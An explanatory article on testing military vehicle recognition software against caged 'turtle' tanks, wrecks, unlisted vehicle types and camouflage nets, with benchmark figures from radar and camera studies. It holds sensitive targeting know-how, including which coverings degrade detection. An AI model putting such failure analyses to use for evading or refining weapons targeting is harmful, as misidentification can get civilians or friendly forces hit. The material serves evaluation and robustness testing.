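# Recognizing modified, damaged and previously unseen vehicle variants in war

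## How a vehicle recognizer works and what counts as a change

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and name objects of military interest in sensor images. Engineers have worked on it for almost fifty years, at first mainly with radar images. Demand for it has grown because drones now send back more video than people can watch. A recognizer here is any software that finds vehicles in sensor images and names their type.

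A recognizer is built from images that show vehicles as they looked when they were recorded. War changes vehicles quickly. Crews weld cages over turrets against drones, hang nets, bolt on extra armor and repaint. Fire leaves hulks that still have the outline of a tank, and factories send out new types that appear in no training image. A tester therefore has to ask what the recognizer does with a vehicle that doesn't match its training images, and what it should do.

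### What the sensors record

A daylight camera records reflected light, which shows a vehicle's outline, color, markings and shadow. It needs light and reasonably clear air, and it is much less useful when something covers the vehicle. Nets and cut branches break up the silhouette and disturb the edges that detectors rely on, according to *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organization TNO.

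A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it works at night. The image shows heat instead of color, so a warm engine deck, an exhaust or recently driven tracks stand out. The same tank can look quite different after a drive than after a cold night, even though nobody has modified it.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from microwave echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite. It is attractive for recognition because it works at night and in any weather, according to *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*. Radar images look little like photographs. Metal corners send back strong echoes, which appear as bright points, and the vehicle casts a radar shadow behind it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists what alters this pattern: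 moving parts such as a turret, the vehicle's configuration and material, camouflage, and even a small change in the angle of view.

### From image to answer

Lincoln Laboratory, a US research center, proposed the classical radar design in 1993, which has three stages. Prescreening discards the parts of a large image that clearly contain no vehicle, discrimination separates real objects from natural clutter in the remaining regions, and classification assigns a type. Zhou and colleagues group the first two stages together as detection. The order matters when investigating a failure because if detection discards a tank covered with netting, the classifier never receives it and the system produces no answer for a person to question.

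Camera systems often merge these steps. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of detectors that dates from 2016, uses a single neural network to predict bounding boxes (rectangles around objects) and class probabilities from the full image. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) credit this design with making detection fast enough for live video.

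With video, the software can also track vehicles, linking detections from frame to frame so that it counts each tank only once. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers at Ukraine's defense ministry, argue in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* that detection on single frames often gives an intelligence officer nothing usable. Analyzing every frame takes too much computing time, so tracking systems may process only about five frames a second. The drone may move so far between two of those frames that the boxes around the same vehicle no longer overlap, and the software then has to match vehicles by appearance and surroundings. Tracking differs from lock-on, in which software follows an object that a person has selected and doesn't need to identify it.

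Recognizers also differ in how specific their classes are. Kostiv and colleagues sort vehicles into heavily armored, lightly armored or unarmored, and trucks. A cage that makes a T-72 look like another tank doesn't change its class in that scheme, but it can cause a recognizer that distinguishes T-72s from T-90s to misidentify it.

### How a network learns its list of types

People first draw a box around each vehicle in a set of images and label it with its type. The network then produces its own boxes and labels, a formula (the loss) turns the mismatch into a number, and the training program adjusts the network's internal weights to make that number smaller. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Military images are scarce, so developers usually start from a network that already has general training. Stein and colleagues took a detector pretrained on large general image collections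 and fine-tuned it on only 360 images, 24 for each of 15 military vehicle types.

In this procedure, using any regularity that separates the types in the training images lowers the loss, whether it is the shape of a turret or the grass on which one of the tanks happened to stand. Nothing directs the network toward the vehicle itself.

The finished classifier then chooses from its list, on the closed-set assumption that every object met in use belongs to one of the types in the training data. An undated presentation by Sandia, a US national laboratory, describes a radar identifier that supports 34 military ground vehicles. A classifier with only 34 outputs would give an image of a thirty-fifth type one of the 34 names. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) wrote that existing recognizers relied on this assumption and were therefore not robust to unknown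 types.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives an idea of how a gap in training data looks to a user. Shaya trained a network on images from ATRNet-STAR, a radar image set of 40 civilian vehicle types, taken at two depression angles (the angle at which the radar looks down). Thirty types had training images at both angles, and ten had them at only one. When tested on those ten at the other angle, 45 degrees away, the network named them correctly 9.0% of the time and gave 89.5% of their images the name of one of the other 30 types. It scored 68.6% on those 30, so the system would have seemed to a user to be coping. This is a milder test than a wholly new vehicle, because the ten types did appear in training. Shaya describes the wrong names as confident, but the experiment counted names, not confidence scores.

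### Three cases that need different answers

A distribution shift is a difference between the images in training and the images in use. Weather, terrain and the appearance of the object can all cause one, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), and a detector has to withstand it both when placing the box and when naming the object.

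*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides such shifts into two kinds. In a covariate shift, the image looks different but the right label stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass receives one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In a semantic shift, the right label is missing from the list, as when a classifier for cats and dogs receives a fox. If X is the image and Y its label, a covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of images that turn up, but not P(Y|X), the label that belongs to a given image. A semantic shift changes P(Y|X). A vehicle example of covariate shift appears in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which includes radar images of two familiar vehicle types seen from a higher angle. Their shadows are smaller, but their types are the same.

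A T-72 fitted with a cage is a known type whose appearance has changed, while a vehicle type absent from training is new to the recognizer. A burned-out T-72 fits neither description well. Its type is on the recognizer's list, but the most important fact about it is that it can no longer fight, which requires a separate label. A recognizer that has only type names can identify the wreck correctly and still mislead its user into thinking the tank works.

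| Case | Right answer | Typical wrong answer | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified known vehicle, such as a tank under a cage or net | The type name, as before | No detection, or the name of a similar type | Missed vehicle |
| Wreck of a known type | The type name, marked as out of action | The type name alone, as if the vehicle still worked | Wasted strike, inflated count of enemy vehicles |
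| New type, absent from the training data | "Unknown" | The name of some type on the list | Civilian or friendly vehicle hit |

Even a common vehicle can be a new type. If a recognizer's list includes only an enemy's armored vehicles, a farm tractor or an ally's troop carrier is a new type.

Open-set recognition means rejecting vehicle types that were absent from training while still recognizing the known ones. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) states the task formally: with K types in training, the system chooses among K + 1 answers, the extra one covering everything else. Sandia's identifier, which has 34 types, would need a 35th answer. A system can detect an object without identifying its type, and Sandia's slides use "vehicle-like" for something that resembles a vehicle more than it does a building or natural clutter. Tamang and colleagues want models both to generalize across changed appearance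 and to reject new classes. These aims conflict, because a recognizer that ignores every change in appearance will also label new types as known ones, and one that flags every change will reject the caged T-72. Methods for producing the extra answer therefore need their own tests.

The line between a modified vehicle and a new type also depends on who wrote the list of vehicle types. An army may file an upgraded T-72 under "T-72" or give it its own entry. A tester has to choose one convention before testing, or the same output will count as right in one report and wrong in another.

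### Reading the scores

A model's confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 attached to its answer. It is usually the largest output of softmax, a formula that makes the scores of all listed types add up to 1. If a network gives T-72 a score of 0.7, BMP-2 0.2 and a truck 0.1, it answers "T-72" with confidence 0.7. If the score is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 answers with that confidence are right. Because the scores add up to 1 even when the vehicle is not on the list, a high score does not prove that it is.

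AUROC measures how well an unfamiliarity score separates unknown from known vehicles. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three known vehicles score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unknown vehicle has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *SASep* (2025) describes this equivalent definition, in which the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, you can't tell from it how a system performs at the one threshold its operators choose. FPR95 is the share of unknown vehicles wrongly accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95%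 of known vehicles.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's performance. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles that it found. Average precision is the precision for one vehicle type, averaged over rising levels of recall. If the images contain two T-72s and the detector's three boxes, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 when it has found the first tank and 2/3 when it has found the second. The average precision is then 0.83, or 83 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The mAP is the mean over all types, so if the only types are the T-72 at 83 and the BMP-2 at 50, it is about 67.

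A box counts as correct only if it has the right name and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its length to one side has an overlap of 0.67. The strict version of mAP, which Stein and colleagues use, averages over ten required overlaps from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box would pass at four of them.

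A single mAP score therefore combines how well a detector finds, locates and names vehicles. When Stein and colleagues tested their detector on seven vehicle types, its mAP was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. They attribute the drop mainly to naming errors, because most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still plainly visible. When vehicles are small and distant, a detector can instead fail to find them. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway to test detectors trained mostly on civilian data. They merged everything from cars to tanks into one class, "vehicle", so the detectors did not have to tell types apart, but the best model still only approached an average precision of 30.

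### MSTAR, and why 99% says little

The best-known test for radar recognizers is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public image set that the US defense research agency DARPA and the Air Force released in the 1990s. Its ten vehicle types are eight Soviet-designed armored vehicles, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, plus a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Current networks get about 99% right, and *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a newer image set, calls the benchmark saturated.

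Two degrees is a small difference, and the training and test images often show the same vehicles. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the vehicles in one version of the test by serial number. In that version, all 299 training images and all 274 test images of the T-72 show a single tank, number A64. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that only two types, the BMP-2 and the T-72, have variants.

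A recognizer can get part of its score without seeing the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on what remained. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With only the vehicle visible, the figure was 98.5%, so the vehicle does carry enough information, but the ordinary score does not show whether a given network relies on the vehicle or the ground. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but this result reproduces a weakness that radar researchers first reported in 2004 and 2005.

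ATRNet-STAR also let Shaya test a network in new scenes. The network scored 96.8% on held-out images from its training scenes but only 22.8% in scenes it had not seen. Hiding the background raised that score to 30.8%. The background had helped the network in its training scenes but hurt it in new ones, even though no vehicle had a cage or net.

The standard MSTAR test contains only those few variants, with no wrecks and no types from outside the list, so the 99% score on it measures accuracy on intact, listed vehicles in familiar surroundings. If 20 of every 100 vehicles in front of a sensor are of unlisted types, a closed-set recognizer that stays 99% accurate on the other 80 labels about 79 of them correctly and gives all 20 unlisted vehicles a wrong label.

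## Testing recognition of vehicles with cages and added armor

A cage or shell changes a vehicle's shape, which is much of the information a recognizer gets from camera images. The extent of the change depends on the design. In Ukraine, crews went from building small frames over the turret to building sheds that enclose a whole tank, and in the spring of 2024 new designs appeared every few days.

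### From roof cages to turtle tanks

The earliest cages, metal frames above the turret roof, appeared shortly before Russia's invasion of February 2022, according to The War Zone's *Bizarre ‘Turtle Tank’ Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely*. The Armourer's Bench, a website that followed these modifications through social media footage, traces the idea to Syria. Business Insider dates the cages to 2023, citing photographs from that June of a T-72B tank and an MT-LB (a tracked carrier) under large, irregular screens. The earlier date may refer to frames over the turret, and the later one to the bigger screens that followed as first-person-view (FPV) drones became common. A pilot steers an FPV drone into its target using the drone's own camera, and can fly it under a roof at a shallow angle. Crews responded by extending the cages, and some enclosed nearly the whole vehicle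 in wire, with chains hanging from the edges.

The War Zone reported that by April 2024 some manufacturers were also offering factory-made cages as an export option. In June 2024 Kyiv Post wrote that Russia had reportedly begun fitting purpose-built grilles to new tanks and armored personnel carriers. Field-built cages vary with the welder and the available scrap, but a factory grille probably has the same shape across a production run, so one set of photographs could represent many vehicles.

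The first turtle tank appeared in a video posted on 8 April 2024. The tank, a T-72 with a mine plow and a trapezoidal shell of sheet steel, was leading an armored column near Krasnohorivka, in the Donetsk region. About a week later The Armourer's Bench recorded a version in corrugated metal, enclosed on all sides so that the turret could not turn. Crews had put similar shelters on BMP infantry fighting vehicles by the end of April and on MT-LBs by early May. One tank in early May had a second layer of cages over its metal sheets. Others had shells of chain-link fence and gratings, so cages and turtle shells are not always distinct. In mid-May photographs of a T-62 showed struts joining the frame to the turret, and several tanks had no visible gun. Later that month Russian television showed a repair crew working on a T-72 that had no turret and now carried troops under its shell. On 17 June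 Ukrainian forces captured a turtle tank intact for the first time. It was a T-62M with a fixed turret and no ammunition for its main gun, covered in a patchwork of rusty and painted sheets, wire fencing and caging.

Many of these vehicles also carried explosive reactive armor, usually Soviet-designed Kontakt-1 bricks. Crews fixed the bricks to side skirts, gratings and even the outside of the shells. The bricks turn a smooth plate into a pattern of blocks and thicken the vehicle's outline. Ukrainian crews have also fitted bricks and cages to American-made Abrams tanks. A network that has learned to associate the blocks with Soviet-designed tanks could misidentify such an Abrams.

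Each design hides different parts of a vehicle depending on the viewpoint. From above, the usual drone view, a tank normally looks like a rectangle with a rounded turret and a long gun, and an anti-drone roof covers those features.

| Form | Outline from the ground | Turret and gun | View from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame or grille over the turret | Taller, with the hull unchanged | Both visible; a frame fixed to the turret turns with it | Bars or mesh across the turret roof and hatches; hull and gun in view |
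| Mesh or gratings around most of the vehicle | Boxy, with the sides showing through the mesh | Partly visible; the turret may not turn freely | Turret shows in fragments, or not at all under an added net |
| Sheet-metal shell with an open front | A shed on tracks | Gun points forward through the opening; the turret turns little or not at all | A metal roof in place of the turret, hatches and engine deck |
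| Closed shell, or shell over a tank without a gun or turret | A shed on tracks, often with a mine plow or rollers in front | Neither visible | A metal roof only |
| Reactive armor bricks | Slightly thicker, with a blocky surface | Both visible | Rows of small rectangles on the surfaces that carry bricks |

The Armourer's Bench dated sightings only up to June 2024, so they can't show which forms were common in 2025 and 2026. That month, the Lowy Institute's *The truth about Russia’s turtle tanks* judged the design likely to be "an evolutionary dead end", but expected that a new version might appear before Ukraine had finished examining the captured one. A tester in 2026 needs recent photographs from the front to choose which forms to test.

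### Obvious to a person, absent from the training images

Turtle tanks are easy to see. Jeffrey Edmonds, a former Abrams crewman, told Business Insider that Soviet-style tanks had the advantage of being small and hard to spot, which a tall cage takes away. He called the turtle tank a "giant target". A cage can make even a motorcycle stand out. Kyiv Post reported that a Ukrainian drone unit found one on a dirt road in broad daylight, after its crew had caged it and wrapped it in green tarpaulin.

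A person who has never seen a turtle tank can still work out what it is from context, because it looks like a shed but drives across a field behind a mine plow at the head of an armored column. A recognizer has only the regularities in its training images. If those images show tanks with visible turrets and guns, a moving metal roof matches none of them. The detector may draw no box, or it may draw one that the classifier labels as a truck. If the training images also include real sheds as unlabeled background, training will have rewarded the detector for ignoring that kind of shape.

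People may spot a vehicle under added armor without being able to identify it. In May 2024 a Russian military blogger showed a vehicle with an armored shell, called the "Scorpion", which he described as a captured tank with a cut-off turret. When drones hit it a few days later, the Ukrainian open-source team CyberBoroshno took it for an unusual MT-LB, while The Armourer's Bench thought it was more likely a T-62M without its gun. Low-resolution video makes identification harder. Thermal drone footage from early May showed the profile of a shell but not how it was built. For some of these vehicles, an image supports no more than "armored vehicle under a shell, type unknown", and a test that accepts only "T-62M" would penalize that answer.

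A brief search found no published test of a recognizer on vehicles fitted with cages or armored shells, so any claim that a product can recognize them needs evidence from its maker. The closest published tests are an experiment that painted grey patterns over vehicle photographs, a small test on video from Ukraine, and a series of radar tests on vehicles with different equipment.

### Grey bars over photographs

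In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, a 2025 study from TNO, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues tested nine vision-language models of the CLIP type. These models train on images paired with text and place both in one mathematical space, where a picture of a tank lies close to the words for it. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with a written description of each candidate vehicle type and picks the closest. Developers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labeled photographs of the vehicles.

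The list had 18 types, including five tanks (T-62, T-72, T-90, Leopard 2 and M1A2), several troop carriers and self-propelled guns, and a military truck. The researchers collected about 50 photographs of each type from public sources and kept roughly 30 of each for testing. They then covered every test image with flat grey in five patterns, from 0% to 100% of the image in steps of 5%. The first pattern was six evenly spaced vertical bars that widened as coverage increased. The second blanked out random cells in a 10-by-10 grid, and the third covered the image from left to right. The last two used fine streaks and dots to imitate rain and snow.

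To sum up each model's results, they used the normalized area under the curve (NAUC). With accuracy A₀ on the clean images and A₁ to A₂₀ at the twenty levels of covering, it is

NAUC = (1/A₀) × (1/20) × [(A₀ + A₁)/2 + (A₁ + A₂)/2 + … + (A₁₉ + A₂₀)/2]

NAUC is the average accuracy over all levels of covering, as a share of the accuracy on clean images. Suppose a test had three levels, with accuracies of 80% on clean images, 60% at half covering and 0% at full covering. The averages of neighboring levels are 70% and 30%, their mean is 50%, and dividing by 80% gives an NAUC of 62.5%. A score of 100% would mean that the covering made no difference to accuracy. No real model can reach that, because the whole image is grey at the last level.

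The model PE-Core-ViT-L/14-336 named 81.0% of the clean photographs correctly and scored an NAUC of 81.1% for bars and 76.7% for the grid. The NAUC for bars is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps, averaged across all widths of bar, so multiplying the two figures of 81% gives the model's average accuracy under bars, about 66%. The last column below gives this average because NAUC alone can mislead a buyer. CLIPA-ViT-G/14-336, for example, kept almost the same share of its accuracy under bars but was less accurate on the clean photographs.

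| Model | Clean accuracy | NAUC, bars | NAUC, grid | NAUC, rain | Average accuracy under bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-ViT-G/14-448 | 88.5% | 83.7% | 80.1% | 69.3% | 74% |
| PE-Core-ViT-L/14-336 | 81.0% | 81.1% | 76.7% | 62.2% | 66% |
| CLIPA-ViT-G/14-336 | 68.5% | 80.0% | 75.2% | 65.0% | 55% |
| PE-Core-ViT-B | 70.5% | 60.1% | 59.3% | 44.1% | 42% |
| CLIP-RN50x4 | 34.8% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 32.6% | 17% |

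Fine, scattered patterns hurt recognition more than large blocks. With about 80% of the image covered, PE-Core-ViT-L/14-336 lost 21.6 percentage points under bars and 60.2 under rain. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a smaller model's answers suggest why. With a sliding edge, these regions stayed on the visible part of the vehicle, but under rain they began to drift into the background at only 20% coverage. Network design also mattered. CLIP-RN50x4, a convolutional network, builds up its representation from small neighborhoods of pixels, so a scattered pattern corrupts it from the start. A transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another early on, had the same clean accuracy of 34.8% but an NAUC for rain of 54.7%, compared with 32.6% for CLIP-RN50x4.

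These are useful measurements of how models cope with missing information, but a painted bar is a poor copy of a cage. The bar hides the background as much as the vehicle, whereas a cage covers only the vehicle. The bar also only removes detail, while a cage adds height and width, casts shadows on the hull, reflects light and may be rusty or painted, all of which can make the vehicle resemble something else in the training images. A cage's effect also depends on the viewpoint, since a roof cage hides little from the front and a great deal from above. Crews seldom add a cage alone, and the vehicle may also have a mine plow, a jammer, a net or a jammed turret.

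It isn't clear which pattern best matches a real cage. Thick slats look like the bars, but chain-link fence seen from a drone is thin and scattered, so it may be more like the rain. In that case, the lower scores are the relevant ones.

The photographs inflate the models' scores in other ways. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a later TNO study that used the same collection, reports that most of the photographs are sharp and show the vehicle in the center, and that the models may have trained on some of these public images. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once, so a difference of a point or two between models may be due to chance.

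### What fine-tuning gained and lost

Van Woerden and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the models, CLIPA-ViT-L/14, in two ways, using 16 training photographs of each vehicle type. A linear probe trains only the final layer, which turns the network's image features into type names. Full fine-tuning adjusts the whole network.

| Version of CLIPA-ViT-L/14 | Clean accuracy | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy, snow | NAUC, bars | Average accuracy, bars |
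|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% | 71.9% | 40% |
| Linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30% | 68.8% | 58% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 42% | 74.3% | 69% |

The paper's abstract gives 88.0% for the clean accuracy of the linear probe, while its table of results gives 84.0%, the figure used here.

Van Woerden and colleagues describe a trade-off in which training on clean photographs raised accuracy on clean photographs but lowered robustness to scattered coverings. Part of the measured loss comes from the definition of NAUC, which divides by clean accuracy, so raising clean accuracy lowers the score even if the model never does worse than before. In the average accuracy columns, calculated by multiplying the published NAUC and clean accuracy, the fully fine-tuned model did better than the original under both snow and bars. In the researchers' own curves, it also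 matched or beat the original at every level of snow.

With snow over 30% of the image, the linear probe named 43.1% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model, probably because the new final layer came to rely on details that are sharp in a clean photograph but vanish under small dots. Under bars, however, the probe's average accuracy rose from about 40% to 58%, so the snow result doesn't settle whether the probe would help with caged vehicles.

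Buyers should ask for the whole curve of accuracy against the amount of covering, because a supplier who retrains a model on new photographs of clean vehicles can truthfully report a large gain even if accuracy at moderate covering has fallen. Van Woerden and colleagues recommend adding realistic coverings to the training images. A model trained on grey bars should then be tested on real cages, because a good score on more grey bars would show only that it had learned to deal with grey bars.

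### Video from Ukraine

Alblas and colleagues tested PE-Core-ViT-L/14-336, which had correctly classified 81.0% of the clean photographs, on frames from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. They cropped 289 images of vehicles from the frames and labeled them by function, such as armored personnel carrier, truck or self-propelled gun. The model classified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third.

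Telling broad classes like these apart should be easier than telling a T-72 from a T-90, so 45% is a poor result. Alblas and colleagues link the spread in scores to video quality. The scores therefore reflect blur, distance and low resolution as well as whatever crews had added to the vehicles, and they don't measure the effect of a cage separately. The same model can do well on one clip and be nearly useless on another from the same war, which a single average over all 289 images would have hidden.

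### Radar tests on other vehicles of the same type

Years before turtle tanks appeared, radar researchers studied a milder version of the problem, asking whether a network trained on one T-72 would still recognize another T-72 with different fittings. MSTAR allows such a test because it includes variants of the BMP-2 and the T-72. Their equipment differs slightly, for example in the side skirts, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*.

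Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017), in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, trained networks on ten types of vehicle, using a single BMP-2 and a single T-72. They scored test images of the vehicles used in training separately from images of two other BMP-2s and two other T-72s, whose serial numbers were absent from training. They also shifted each image at random, so that the vehicle was not always in the center. Another research group's network, which they rebuilt for comparison, correctly classified 90.5% of the images of familiar vehicles and 84.1% of the images of unfamiliar ones.

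The 6.4-point gap imperfectly measures the effect of changing the vehicle. The familiar group includes all ten types, but the unfamiliar group has only BMP-2s and T-72s, so the gap also depends on how hard those two types are to tell from the rest. The gap can also be narrowed. The best network that Wang and colleagues built themselves scored 98.5% on the familiar group and 97.2% on the unfamiliar one. They trained it with a second penalty that pulled images of the same type together inside the network and pushed different types apart. This left more room for a new T-72 to look slightly different without being mistaken for a BMP-2.

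Later networks did well on larger sets of variants. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, trained on a single T-72 and one vehicle each of three other types. They tested on 2,710 images of five other T-72s, whose fuel containers and other accessories differed. Almost all the methods they compared scored above 95%, and their own reached 98.49%. It scored 98.36% on a second set with different production versions of the BMP-2 and T-72.

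Wang and colleagues' networks chose among ten types and Li and colleagues' among four, so these percentages don't directly measure progress from 2017 to 2023. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, warns that papers divide up MSTAR in too many ways for their results to be compared directly.

Two results from Li and colleagues bear more directly on cages. They tried an older technique that keeps only the vehicle and deletes the rest of the image, including the shadow. On the T-72s with changed equipment, this lowered one network's accuracy from 96.69% to 91.41% and another's from 97.29% to 90.79%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of the gun barrel's shadow, which had helped the networks recognize a T-72. A turtle shell can hide the barrel, and some crews remove it altogether. In a separate test, they set small squares in the area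 of the vehicle, up to 15 by 15 pixels, to zero. With the largest squares, the accuracy of their own method fell from 99.64% to 86.51%, and that of the weakest other method fell to 69.06%.

Zeroed squares have the same main fault as grey bars, because they remove echoes without adding any. A steel shell would add strong echoes of its own and block those from the turret beneath it. A wire cage's effect depends on the size of its openings relative to the radar's wavelength, which is 3 centimeters for MSTAR's 10-gigahertz radar. An extra fuel drum changes a few bright points in the image, so scores in the high nineties for such changes give little reason to expect similar scores for a tank inside a steel shell.

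### Running a sound test

Testers can isolate the effect of a cage by borrowing one tank and photographing it with and without a cage fitted. The photographs of caged and uncaged tanks that circulate online show different tanks in different places, so comparing them would mix the effect of the cage with that of the vehicle, the season and the camera. Using a borrowed tank also gives testers an indisputable label, which footage like that of the "Scorpion" does not provide. The turret should point the same way in both sets of photographs, and anything else that crews usually add, such as a net or a plow, should be tested in a separate round.

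Each photograph of a vehicle with a cage needs a matching one taken from the same spot without it. In a hypothetical test of 100 such pairs, the recognizer might be right on both images in 60 pairs, right only without the cage in 25, right only with it in 3, and wrong on both in 12. Its accuracy would be 85% without the cage and 63% with it. If the cage made no difference, the 28 pairs in which only one answer was right should split about evenly, so a split of 25 to 3 is evidence that the cage lowers accuracy. A hundred frames from one slow drone pass are nearly identical, however, and provide much less evidence than a hundred separate views.

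Test images of caged and uncaged vehicles have to share a viewpoint, because viewpoint can affect recognition as much as the cage does. In Shaya's radar experiments, networks trained at one depression angle scored between 83% and 89% on other images from that angle. The average was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Camera-based detectors have a similar weakness. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained civilian detectors on drone footage of Chinese cities, the detectors improved on military vehicles seen from the air and got worse on those seen from the ground. If the caged tanks in a test come from drone video and the uncaged ones from parades, the test can't show whether the cages caused a drop in accuracy. For a recognizer that will work from drones, the paired images should be taken from above at several heights and angles, with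 a separate score for each angle.

A tester should also put the same cage on another type of vehicle. If the recognizer labels a caged BMP-2 a "T-72", it has learned to associate the cage with that name, much as radar networks associate a patch of ground with a vehicle. The risk is higher after retraining on photographs from the front, where one type may have carried most of the cages. The test should also include caged trucks and motorcycles, and ordinary sheds, to check whether the recognizer now reports a tank wherever it finds sheet metal. If the recognizer was trained on caged vehicles, the test must use cages that were not in the training data.

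Finding a vehicle and naming it need separate scores, but most published experiments measure only one of them. The single-class test by Liezenga and colleagues measured finding, while Alblas and colleagues measured naming, using vehicles already cut out of their images. Suppose that in the 100 pairs above the detector found 95 of the uncaged vehicles and 90 of the caged ones. Of these, the classifier correctly named 85 of the 95 uncaged vehicles (89%) and 63 of the 90 caged ones (70%). Most of the drop in the overall score then comes from naming errors, and an analyst who sees the box can still look at the image and correct the name. If the detector had instead found only 63 caged vehicles and the classifier had named them all correctly, the overall score would also be 63%, but no analyst would have been prompted to check the other 37 tanks.

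## Testing recognition under nets, paint and adversarial patterns

Crews fit cages to stop drones, and any effect on recognition software is a by-product. Branches, nets and camouflage paint are meant to hide the vehicle or confuse anyone looking for it. A tank under a net is still a modified known vehicle, so a recognizer should still identify its type. Researchers have measured how well recognizers do this when vehicles are covered by foliage or nets, or carry computer-generated patterns designed to defeat a particular model. Photographs and expert opinions exist for the black-and-white stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026, but no measurements have been published.

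### What branches and nets do to an image

A covering that works in one kind of image may do little in another. The table gives the usual effects, though the covering's thickness, the weather and the time since the engine last ran can change all of them.

| Covering | Visible light | Thermal infrared | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut branches, hay or moss | Hides edges, wheels and shadows; matches the ground until the leaves dry | Covers part of the warm surface; heat shows through the gaps | Adds weak, scattered echoes; a thin layer leaves the hull's echo strong |
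| Ordinary net | Breaks up the outline and drapes over the gun | Warms up where it lies on hot metal; heat shows through the holes | Lets most of the signal through if it contains no metal |
| Multispectral net | Changes color and texture; a fitted one leaves the overall shape visible | Weakens or breaks up the pattern of heat | Scatters or absorbs part of the signal if it has a radar layer; otherwise changes little |

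In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that camouflage can't suppress reflected light, emitted heat and polarization all at once, so even a net designed for several kinds of sensor leaves something to detect. Polarization is the direction in which light waves vibrate. At some angles, light reflected from a smooth surface such as glass or gloss paint vibrates mostly in one direction, which a special camera can measure. Living leaves also strongly reflect near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red. A dye that looks leaf-green to the eye may not, so a cheap net can stand out in a near-infrared image.

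Hiding a vehicle is different from making it look like something else. *A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines its subject as finding objects that blend into their surroundings. A netted tank in a tree line poses that problem, and if the net works, the detector draws no box. If the same tank is in an open field with its turret and gun covered, the detector may draw a box but give it the wrong name. Decoys cause false detections, where the detector draws a box but there is no vehicle. Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. A test report should count missed vehicles, misnamed vehicles and false detections, because a covering can reduce one kind of error and increase another.

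### Foliage, nets and multispectral nets in the TNO test

The most useful measurements of real camouflage come from a TNO experiment by Stein and colleagues, in which a detector's mAP fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The detector, MM GroundingDINO, had trained on 360 photographs of 15 vehicle types, all without camouflage. The researchers searched public websites for camouflaged examples and found them for only seven of the types: the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle, the PzH 2000 and M109 self-propelled howitzers, and the Fennek, a wheeled scout car. They tested the detector on 303 photographs of these types under camouflage (93 under foliage, 141 under ordinary netting and 69 under multispectral nets) and 190 without it.

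The detector scored 54.1 on foliage, 60.4 on ordinary nets and 75.4 on multispectral nets. Stein and colleagues attribute the lower scores to branches and loose netting disrupting the vehicle's shape, whereas a multispectral net changes the surface but leaves most of the contours visible.

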